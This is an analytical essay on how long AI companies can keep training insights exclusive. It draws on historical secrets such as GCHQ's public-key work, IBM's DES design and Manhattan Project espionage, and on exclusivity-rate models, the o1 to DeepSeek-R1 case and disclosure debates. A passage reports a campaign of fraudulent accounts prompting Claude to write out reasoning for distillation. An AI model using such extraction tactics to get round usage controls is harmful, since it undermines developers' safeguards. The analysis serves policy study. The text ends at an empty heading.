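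Peter Williams ran Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, and sold eight of Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker that resells to others. The tools were only for the US government and its allies. Uren's *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (2025) recounts that Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, so he had presumably passed government vetting. He was sentenced to 87 months in prison, according to Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026). Trenchant estimated its loss at $35 million, though ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which tools he sold.

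### Two mathematical secrets

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and managing huge numbers of keys was difficult for the armed forces. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out that they might not need to share one. Ellis says in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that his proof relied on look-up tables far too large to build. He circulated it inside the agency in January 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found others. The idea is now called public-key cryptography, and it protects much internet traffic.

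In Williamson's simplest method, two people openly agree on a number *x* and a large number *q*, and after every calculation they keep only the remainder on division by *q*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *x*^*a*, and the other picks a secret number *b* and sends *x*^*b*. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, which gives both of them *x*^(*ab*) to use as a key. An eavesdropper sees *x*^*a* and *x*^*b* but, if the numbers are large enough, has no practical way to work out *a* or *b*.

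Outsiders soon found the same ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in 1976. That November they published a key exchange almost identical to the one Williamson had written up for GCHQ three months earlier. In April 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a more general version of Cocks's method. GCHQ was a little over six years ahead on the basic idea and about three years and four months ahead on the first practical method. Outsiders also published a scheme that GCHQ had not thought of, based on a different mathematical puzzle, but it turned out to be weak.

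GCHQ did not reveal its discovery until 1997, as the NSA confirms in *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a page honouring the three men. During the last 20 years of its silence, GCHQ was mainly concealing who had made the discovery first.

A team at IBM kept its secret for longer. Around 1974 it designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977. The team already knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built DES to resist it. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains how the attack works and why IBM kept it secret. Coppersmith was one of the ten developers the paper names.

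The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way. DES combines parts of each message with the secret key, using an operation written ⊕ that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If *a* and *b* are matching parts of the two messages and *k* is part of the key, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The key cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key. At each stage of the cipher, some input differences make certain output differences especially likely. The attacker can deduce parts of the key by encrypting many pairs of messages and looking for those patterns.

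The government published the full DES cipher, but after talks with the NSA, IBM withheld the reasons for its design because they would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. Many outsiders suspected that DES had a hidden weakness. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying the attack in 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990, about 16 years after IBM knew of it.

The attack was worth hiding. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) reports that it could break DES in two minutes on a personal computer when the cipher was reduced from 16 rounds of scrambling to 8. The attack also broke versions of FEAL, a newer cipher whose designers did not know about it. Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir about IBM's earlier work only after they had published their own. He would not say whether his team knew of a stronger attack.

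Neither secret is known to have held against a determined state. Academic papers show when academics found the ideas, but Soviet cryptographers might have discovered or stolen them earlier and kept quiet for the same reasons GCHQ and IBM did. The two cases are much better evidence about independent rediscovery than about espionage.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, used many of the measures that RAND would now place at its higher security levels. Its managers divided the work into compartments and put suspected scientists under surveillance. Its security agents worked undercover as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that the agents also dealt with more than 1,500 leaks of secret information and about 100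 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental.

Germany and Japan heard rumours of the Manhattan Project, but their spies never got inside it. The Soviet Union did much better, as the US Department of Energy's historians describe in *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. In September 1941, almost a year before the US Army took charge of the work, Soviet intelligence learned that Britain and the United States were discussing a bomb. A Soviet physicist also noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and warned Stalin.

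Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass passed on secrets from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. They worked there at the same time, but none knew the others were spying. Most of the Manhattan Project's spies volunteered because they sympathised with communism, and historians doubt that anybody could have kept them all out. Limiting staff to the information they needed for their work did not stop Fuchs, a physicist who needed to know about the design.

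The Manhattan Project's managers thought they had kept the secret. Their 1944 internal history claimed that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. Steven Aftergood, who quotes it in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014), calls the claim mistaken. Klaus Fuchs did not confess to spying until 1950, and Theodore Hall's spying became public only in the mid-1990s. An AI company could similarly go years or decades without learning that its training methods had been stolen.

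Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union took until August 1949 to test a bomb almost identical to the one the Americans had tested in 1945. Historians estimate that spying saved it at least 12 to 18 months. The physics behind the bomb was already public, and the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Perfect secrecy might therefore have extended the American lead by a year or two, but it would not have prevented a Soviet bomb.

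The weapons laboratories later lost more information. A presidential advisory board wrote in *Management and Planning* that sensitive nuclear weapons information "was certainly lost," after a decade in which the Energy Department had cut security spending by about a third.

### Why some secrets lasted longer

| Secret | Who knew | Size | Others working on the problem | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
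| Public-key cryptography | A small group at GCHQ | A few lines of mathematics | A few academics | 3 to 6 years before outsiders found it |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About ten IBM developers, several consultants and some NSA staff | One idea | A few academics | About 16 years before outsiders published it |
| Bomb design | Many scientists and engineers, in compartments | A large project with a compact core | Soviet, German and Japanese physicists | Spies passed it on during the work |
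| CIA hacking tools | Users of one development network | At least 180 gigabytes | Other intelligence agencies | An employee stole them, and nobody noticed for a year |

The two mathematical ideas stayed secret longest although they were the easiest to carry away, so a small secret can be kept. Few people knew them, and few academics were working on cryptography at the time. The task force thought WikiLeaks had probably not obtained the CIA's "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the agency's tools. The folder was better guarded than the files WikiLeaks published, and its size of several terabytes may also have protected it.

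Four cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, an effort as large as the Manhattan Project needs many people and also attracts more spies.

AI companies have a harder time keeping secrets than GCHQ and IBM did, because more of their staff have to know each one and thousands of researchers elsewhere are working on the same problems. But an AI company may need to keep a method secret for only a few months, while the CIA wanted to protect its tools for as long as they worked.

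### What the base rate can tell an AI company

Thefts of secrets become public far more often than successes in keeping them. The public can read the CIA's findings only because lawyers used the report as evidence in a criminal case and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted copy. Secrets that nobody stole do not come out through court cases. Coppersmith refused to answer Biham and Shamir, so IBM may have kept another secret for longer. The record also omits undetected thefts, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower than it suggests.

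The record leaves out many secrets that were successfully kept, but this matters less when judging whole organisations, because few are comparable. The NSA and the CIA are the main American agencies that build hacking tools, and outsiders published large collections of both agencies' tools within about a year. It's reasonable to expect that a large AI company will lose something important if a capable state spends a decade trying to steal its secrets.

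The second premise depends on the chance of losing a particular secret, which can be low even at an organisation that has had a serious breach. If an agency with 100 secrets suffered one theft in 20 years and lost ten of them, it would appear on lists of security disasters, but each secret would have faced an average risk of only 0.5 per cent a year (10 ÷ 100 ÷ 20). Spies don't choose at random, so the most valuable secrets would face a higher risk. The real figures are unknown for all the organisations in the record.

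Most of the breaches also involved data, tools or network access, which a thief can use immediately, unlike a training method. The nuclear spies and the hackers who breached F5 took design knowledge or descriptions of flaws, so their thefts are better comparisons for the theft of AI research. At an AI company, knowledge is harder to separate from usable material, since someone who copies the training code also gets the ideas in it.

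How long a secret must last can matter as much as how many people know it. IBM's ten developers kept quiet for 16 years, a total of 160 person-years in which somebody could have talked. An AI company that tells 200 employees about a tenfold insight and needs them to keep it secret for ten months has a total of about 167 person-years. At an assumed risk of 0.5 per cent per person per year, the chance of at least one leak is about 55 per cent for IBM and 57 per cent for the AI company.

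The IBM figure leaves out the consultants and the NSA staff, so the AI company's task may be no harder by this measure. But the AI company's researchers often move to rival companies, and they face intruders with AI agents, a threat IBM's team did not face in the 1970s.

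## How long a withheld insight stays exclusive

An AI company can lose a secret without a leak. A rival laboratory can discover it independently, as outsiders did with GCHQ's method, or work it out by studying a product the company sells. The exclusivity period is the time from a discovery until an outside party has the same insight by any of these routes. The second premise holds only if this period is long enough to be useful.

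### A model with three rates

Suppose each route has a constant rate, meaning the average number of times a year it would deliver the insight to an outsider. Let *l* be the rate of leaks, *r* the rate of rediscovery and *i* the rate of inference from a released product. If the routes are independent, the chance that an insight is still exclusive after *t* years is

e^(−(*l* + *r* + *i*)*t*),

and the mean exclusivity period is

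1 / (*l* + *r* + *i*).

The rates add because any one route can end the exclusivity on its own. Nobody has measured these rates for an AI company, so the ones below are invented.

| Invented case | Leaks a year | Rediscoveries a year | Inferences a year | Mean period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| Starting case, all leaks stopped | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 8 months |
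| Starting case, four times the leaks | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.4 months |
| Obscure problem, no product | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 20 months |
| Obscure problem, all leaks stopped | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 years |
| Published at once | – | – | – | None |

How long individual secrets last would vary widely around these means. In the starting case, half of all secrets would last no more than about four months, and roughly one in seven would last more than a year.

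Despite the leaks in the security record, withholding an insight keeps it exclusive for longer than publishing it, which ends the exclusivity period immediately. In the starting case, a company with poor security gets six months of exclusivity. Leaks would have to be 21 times as frequent to cut that to one month.

Perfect security adds only two months in the starting case, because rivals would soon discover the insight on their own. It adds far more when few outsiders are working on the problem, as with GCHQ's and IBM's secrets. Leaks are then almost the only threat, and stopping them extends the mean period of exclusivity from 20 months to ten years.

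A rival can also catch up by compensating for the missing efficiency in other ways. On the RAND figures, large companies would need about 10 months to do this for a tenfold gain and 1.8 months for a 1.5-fold gain. If *w* is this time in years and *s* is the sum of the three rates, the average delay is (1 − e^(−*sw*)) / *s*. In the starting case, that is 4.9 months for the tenfold gain and 1.6 months for the smaller one. Stopping every leak would raise the first delay to 5.8 months but barely change the second, so a company has little reason to pay for strict security around ordinary improvements.

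### One rival or all of them

Real rates change over time. The risk of a leak grows as more employees learn the secret, and rediscovery becomes easier as chips get cheaper and related research advances. Rivals can't infer the secret from a product until the product is released. If the company in the starting case held back its product for six months, the mean period of exclusivity would rise only to 7.1 months, because leaks and rediscovery would continue in the meantime. The routes also affect one another, since a leaked hint can help a rival's researchers rediscover the insight.

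A bigger weakness of the model is that it covers only the time until the first outsider gets the insight. A theft usually gives the insight to one rival rather than to all of them at once, as publication does. If ten rivals each have an independent rate of 0.2 a year for getting it by any route, their combined rate is 2, so the first gets it after six months on average, as before. The fifth gets it after about 3.2 years.

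That example assumes that rivals keep their findings secret. If the first rival to find the insight publishes it, the others have it too, which is roughly what happened with reasoning models.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), followed in September.

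DeepSeek started from its existing language model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, it skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples. The model instead wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program rewarded the correct ones. For mathematics, the program compared the final result with the known answer, and for code it ran tests. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning in a marked section before its answer. DeepSeek then compared each answer's reward, *r*, with those of the other answers in the group:

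*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct, each correct answer has an *A* of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training reinforces each correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. Nobody showed the model how to reason, yet its answers grew longer and it began to check its own steps. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this training.

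R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and further training on writing and other general tasks. R1 scored 79.8 per cent in the same competition. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. It also reports that another setting harms performance if too low and makes training unstable if too high. A rival would otherwise have had to pay for experiments to learn this.

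DeepSeek could have worked out the method from o1 or from published research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. But Cloutier and colleagues say that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more compute when they answer. DeepSeek's formula for comparing answers also came from a paper published that year.

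In February 2026 OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek had used distillation in "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Distillation means training on another model's answers, which differs from stealing the method behind o1. Independent evidence for the accusation is thin. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions an analysis of models' favourite words and phrases that could suggest DeepSeek trained on text from OpenAI's models and later from Google's. Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give the analysis, and had also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have learned from DeepSeek's.

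Answers copied from another company's model could have helped DeepSeek build the base model or the set of readable examples. But they are a poor explanation for R1-Zero's gain of 62 percentage points, because that stage needed only problems with checkable answers. The published method was valuable to everyone else because it works without such copying.

It is hard to say how long OpenAI's insight stayed exclusive. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, but R1 was still 12.1 points behind o1 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which used a separate set of machine learning tasks, also found that the first R1 had not really caught up. Other companies may have been much faster. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning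 training within about two weeks of o1's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it in September 2024, so the insight was probably exclusive before then. For a laboratory that relied on published work, the exclusivity ended in January 2025, when DeepSeek explained the method.

### What the lag of open models measures

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, provide a more regular measure of how quickly outsiders catch up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on its index of many benchmarks. It then found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the best model's. An earlier analysis, covering January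 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked only at hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considered the long attacks weaker evidence because it had tested fewer of them, and it warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model 6 to 7 months behind on hacking.

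Cloutier and colleagues claim that open models take half as long to catch up in each new generation. Their figures for the last two generations show a smaller drop, from 8.5 months for reasoning models to between 4.8 and 6 months for models that carry out long tasks as agents. They also chose different tests for each generation.

These figures can overstate how long an insight stays exclusive, because a rival can have the insight long before it has a model to match. Epoch AI points out that a company that learned a method on the day of a product's release might still need three months for a new training run. It might also lack the chips. According to *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, in the newsletter Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's new AI chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000.

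The lag can also understate how long an insight stays exclusive. It is measured from a model's release, but the developer may have known the methods for much longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so any new technique in it was at least seven months old at release. A rival can also match a score without the original insight, by using more compute or a different method. Epoch AI adds that its figure may understate the gap in ability, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

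The open-model lag is most useful for judging misuse risk, because it gives an estimate of when anyone with enough hardware will be able to run a comparable model without the developer's controls. A company can't use it to predict how long a particular training method will stay secret.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is one reason a lag in ability can be so short. Originally, a small model learned from all the probabilities that a larger one assigned to possible next words, but a company copying a rival's product usually has only the text it outputs.

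DeepSeek used R1 in this way to improve smaller models, with about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI estimates that they contained about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A model with 32 billion weights then scored 72.6 per cent in the mathematics competition, not far below R1's 79.8, but one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A copied model may do well on the tests its developer targeted and worse elsewhere. Developers also still need their own reinforcement learning to produce reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

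Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Anthropic calls the method legitimate. Early in 2026, however, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of breaking its terms of service. Computer Weekly reports Anthropic's claim that the three Chinese companies created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that resellers spread the traffic over large networks of accounts, but that it could recognise the campaigns by their volume and repetitive structure and had traced accounts to specific researchers. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced training material for a reasoning model.

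In a letter dated 12 February, OpenAI told Congress that Chinese companies were reaching its models through third-party services and unauthorised resellers. It said these companies had moved from collecting the models' reasoning to using systems that also generate, clean and rank training data. On the same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to copy its Gemini model's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

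Computer Weekly's article includes no reply from the Chinese companies, but it points out that their accusers have trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked the three American companies how their conduct differed from distillation and received no answer before publication. The comparison is a fair reply to the charge of theft, but it is irrelevant to whether the campaigns took place or how well they worked.

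Anthropic's figures are specific, but only Anthropic has the records needed to check them. They measure attempts to copy and are little evidence of whether those attempts worked. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its small models. That much data could plausibly improve a model a lot.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and two senior US officials called its alleged distillation of American models "stealing." Transformer noted that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' ingenuity. In a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on hacking. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weakness. If so, copying may transfer some abilities much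 better than others.

Distillation doesn't end an insight's exclusivity, because a rival can copy a model's answers without learning how its developer trained it. But the secret may then be worth less. For someone worried about misuse, a copied hacking ability is as dangerous as one built from scratch. Closed publication can't prevent this copying, so the developer has to restrict who can use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or detect and block the accounts that copy it.

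### The news that something works

Announcing a result, even without details, can also shorten the exclusivity period, because rivals learn what is possible, as Bostrom noted. Epoch AI compares this to the breaking of the four-minute mile.

The best-documented example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its announcement, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the general outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact structure or training details, which DeepMind published the day RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a measure of accuracy, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. The announcement and the outline had been enough for the team to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the withheld details may account for some of the remaining gap.

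If an announcement on the day of discovery tripled the rate of rediscovery to 3.0 a year in the invented starting case, the mean exclusivity period would fall from six months to three. Keeping quiet would then be worth more than stopping every leak, and it costs much less than guarded buildings. But a company can't sell a clearly better product without revealing that something has changed.

A lab that knows a method exists still has to get it running. Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could just copy the leaders' methods, they would need far fewer experiments.

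### Automated research

AI systems that do research could speed up rediscovery by letting a rival test many more ideas at once. They could also help rivals infer the insight from released products more quickly. Intruders already use AI agents to break in. If automation doubled the rates of rediscovery and inference in the starting case and left the leak rate unchanged, the mean exclusivity period would fall from 6 months to 3.4 months.

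The discoverer would be working faster too. At double speed, it could do nearly seven months of research at the old pace in 3.4 months, so its lead in research could grow slightly even as its lead in time shrank. Epoch AI expects the companies with the most compute to benefit most, because they can run more copies of the best models. In April 2026 it described the effect as perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing," and thought that would probably change within a few years. Transformer reported in July that OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. Rediscovery might therefore become much quicker among a few large companies while smaller ones fell further behind.

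Whether a shorter period is still useful depends on who needs the time. Safety researchers with the same automated help might get as much done in three months as they used to in six. A legislature or a hospital's IT department would probably still work at its old speed and have only half as long to prepare.

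## Whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

A hospital's IT department can use a few months' delay only if someone tells it what to fix. Computer security researchers have argued for decades that secrecy leaves flaws unrepaired while attackers keep finding them. If the same holds for AI research, withholding findings could make the public less safe.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The argument usually starts from a rule in Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. He wanted a system that could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) recount in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. In modern terms, a cipher should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later told designers to assume that "the enemy knows the system being used."

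Williamson's key exchange meets this standard. Anyone may know the method and the numbers *x* and *q*, and only *a* and *b* have to stay secret. If those two numbers leak, the people using them can pick new ones in a moment, but replacing a design that millions of people use may take years.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule about what the designer of a defence should not rely on, so it doesn't settle whether someone who finds an attack should publish it. DES followed the principle, since the full cipher was public and only the key was secret, yet IBM could still keep differential cryptanalysis to itself. That secrecy did have a drawback, because FEAL's designers built a cipher that was vulnerable to the attack.

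At an AI company, the principle applies to safeguards. A filter that stops a model from helping with a cyberattack should work even if the attacker knows how the filter was designed. The principle doesn't require the company to publish its training methods, because they aren't safeguards.

Critics of secrecy can still fairly object to any safety plan that fails once a rival learns the method. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to hiding as the main protection. A closed publication norm can meet that objection if it is meant to allow time for other measures, but not if it replaces them.

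### From full disclosure to deadlines

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, people who found software flaws shared them through email lists such as Bugtraq and online magazines. Some practised full disclosure, publishing all the details to everyone at once. This warned users that they were at risk, but it also told attackers about the flaws, often before anyone had written a patch (a fix for the software).

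Most of the field now accepts coordinated disclosure as the compromise. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, waits, and then publishes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) describes the usual timetable as publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the maker finishes one sooner, so that users have time to install it.

Disclosure deadlines exist because a software maker that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has little reason to pay for a repair. Hall and colleagues describe it as received wisdom among security researchers that transparency brings quicker fixes. That belief is reasonable for a company with engineers to spare and a reputation to protect, but a volunteer who maintains free software in their spare time may be just as slow with a deadline as without one.

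A patch also protects only the people who install it. WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a software flaw secret is safer than disclosing it if nobody else is likely to find it. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, questioned whether looking for flaws and disclosing them was worthwhile. If a program has a huge number of flaws and attackers rarely find the same ones as defenders, fixing a flaw does little to reduce the number attackers can exploit, while announcing it helps them attack machines that haven't been updated.

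Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how often this overlap occurs. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) and Andy Bogart studied zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. They obtained a private collection dated 2002 to 2016 and checked how many of the flaws had since become public. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used the records of four software projects to count the serious flaws that two different parties had reported.

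| | Ablon | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | A private collection of zero-days | 2,679 flaws reported to Chrome, Android, Firefox and OpenSSL |
| Second discovery | Somebody else finds the flaw and discloses it | Another party reports it, usually before a patch is public |
| Early rate | 0.87% after 90 days | 6.9% for Chrome and 13.9% for Android after a month |
| Longer rate | 5.7% after a year, 40% after 14 years | 12.7% overall, from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android |

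The RAND percentages come from CyberScoop's reporting. The average zero-day in the collection lasted 6.9 years, but The Intercept (2017) noted that a quarter survived less than 18 months and about a quarter lasted a decade or longer. RAND found no pattern that an owner could use to predict whether a zero-day would be short-lived or long-lived.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of flaws. People who report flaws for a reward often examine the same popular products with similar tools, so they find the same flaws. People who collect zero-days for private use have good reason to prefer obscure ones.

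Both estimates could also be too low. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy mostly worry about foreign agencies that find a flaw and tell nobody. Herr and colleagues could seldom see second discoveries made after a patch came out, because people then had little reason to report them. Some second discoveries made before a patch are missing too. For example, two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. On the other hand, Herr's team lowered its first estimates for Chrome and Firefox after discovering that some "duplicates" came from Google's automatic testing or from one person reporting twice.

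Neither study describes 2026 very well, because many people now search for flaws with the same AI models. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that the project's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" as researchers using the same tools reported the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

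A high rediscovery rate is a strong reason to disclose a software flaw, because attackers will soon find it anyway and the maker can fix it. It is a weaker reason to publish a capability insight. Fast rediscovery reduces the time that secrecy gains, but it doesn't give defenders a way to use the published method.

### What decides the balance

AI researchers borrowed heavily from computer security when they argued about GPT-2. One of the Brown University students who replicated it criticised OpenAI's long delay in releasing the model, noting that details of software flaws are often held back for only about a month. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later released his own team's model in full, saying that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

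Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought the borrowing was careless and set out what the comparison depends on.

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would know without the publication, since attackers may discover the same thing themselves or hear it from each other. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as a reason to publish, because every researcher could say the same. They suggest that a researcher ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field." That is the right test for a norm, though a laboratory acting alone is still affected by what its rivals publish.

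The balance also depends on whether attackers can use the knowledge. An attacker has to read the work, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. Who is in that zone depends on what is published. Finished code helps less skilled people, a deep idea helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it, and model weights help those who can't afford a training run.

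Defenders face the same two questions, but they also need a solution. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many people would work on a solution because of the publication, whether an effective one is possible, and how much it would cost to spread. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks in each building, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security, where fixes can be sent over the internet.

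The framework covers deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open science. It also assigns no weights to its factors, so two people can agree on every factor and still disagree about the net effect.

### A flaw, a voice and a training method

Shevlane and Dafoe discuss software flaws and faked voices. The last column below applies their questions to a general method for training models with less compute.

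| Question | Software flaw | Method for faking voices | Cheaper training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Quite possibly, though estimates differ | Well-funded ones might, most fraudsters would not | Large rivals probably would, small groups much later |
| Who can use it? | Almost anyone, once attack code exists | Almost anyone, once somebody builds a tool | Groups with chips, data and engineers |
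| Is there a fix? | Usually a complete one | Partial ones | None for the method itself |
| How fast can the fix spread? | Within days if updates are automatic | Slowly, as people change their habits | There is nothing to spread |

The voice case is based on a real fraud, in which criminals telephoned a company using an imitation of its chief executive's voice. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice. A firm can require its staff to call back before sending money, but nobody can quickly get every household to do the same.

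Software that detects fake voices would help somewhat, but it might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake. Attackers can also train their systems against a detector. In tests of Grover, the text generator mentioned earlier, the fakes that remained after its detector had filtered out the obvious ones were harder to catch unless the detector was retrained on many of them.

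A cheaper training method cannot be patched the way a software flaw can. The owner of a flawed program can correct the mistake so that the attack stops working, but a training method works because of how learning algorithms behave, and no update will stop it from working on someone else's chips. The nearest example in Shevlane and Dafoe's paper is uranium enrichment, where a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker.

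Defenders can still prepare for stronger models if laboratories keep their methods secret. They can repair software or check orders for dangerous genetic material, as long as laboratories tell them roughly how capable the models will be and when. But rivals who learn from the warning that a method exists will find it sooner.

Defenders could use a published method to train better defensive models. Whether they end up better off depends on whether the stronger models favour attack or defence, which may differ between hacking and biology. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

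### Open study as a source of safety methods

Supporters of openness reply that the way to fix a dangerous AI system is to understand such systems better, and that outsiders can't help if they can't study them. Hall and colleagues argue similarly that in security, papers describing attacks were once controversial, but researchers came to value them because they taught other designers what to avoid. Such a paper could have helped FEAL's designers.

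This reply is strongest for loss of control, where the fault is in the AI system and its developers are the people who need the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a researcher might publish in the hope that others will find a fix, or hold the work back until it is safe to publish. The choice is easy if a fix is nearly ready. It is much harder when the problem is controlling very capable AI, because nobody knows how long a fix would take or who would find it.

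The reply also applies better to some findings than to others. A researcher testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer would benefit from knowing how the developer rewarded that reasoning, but would learn little from a trick that cuts the cost of the same training run by a factor of 1.5. Often such researchers mainly need access to the model, which a developer can provide while keeping the training recipe private, although outside safety research still loses something without it.

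### Defenders first

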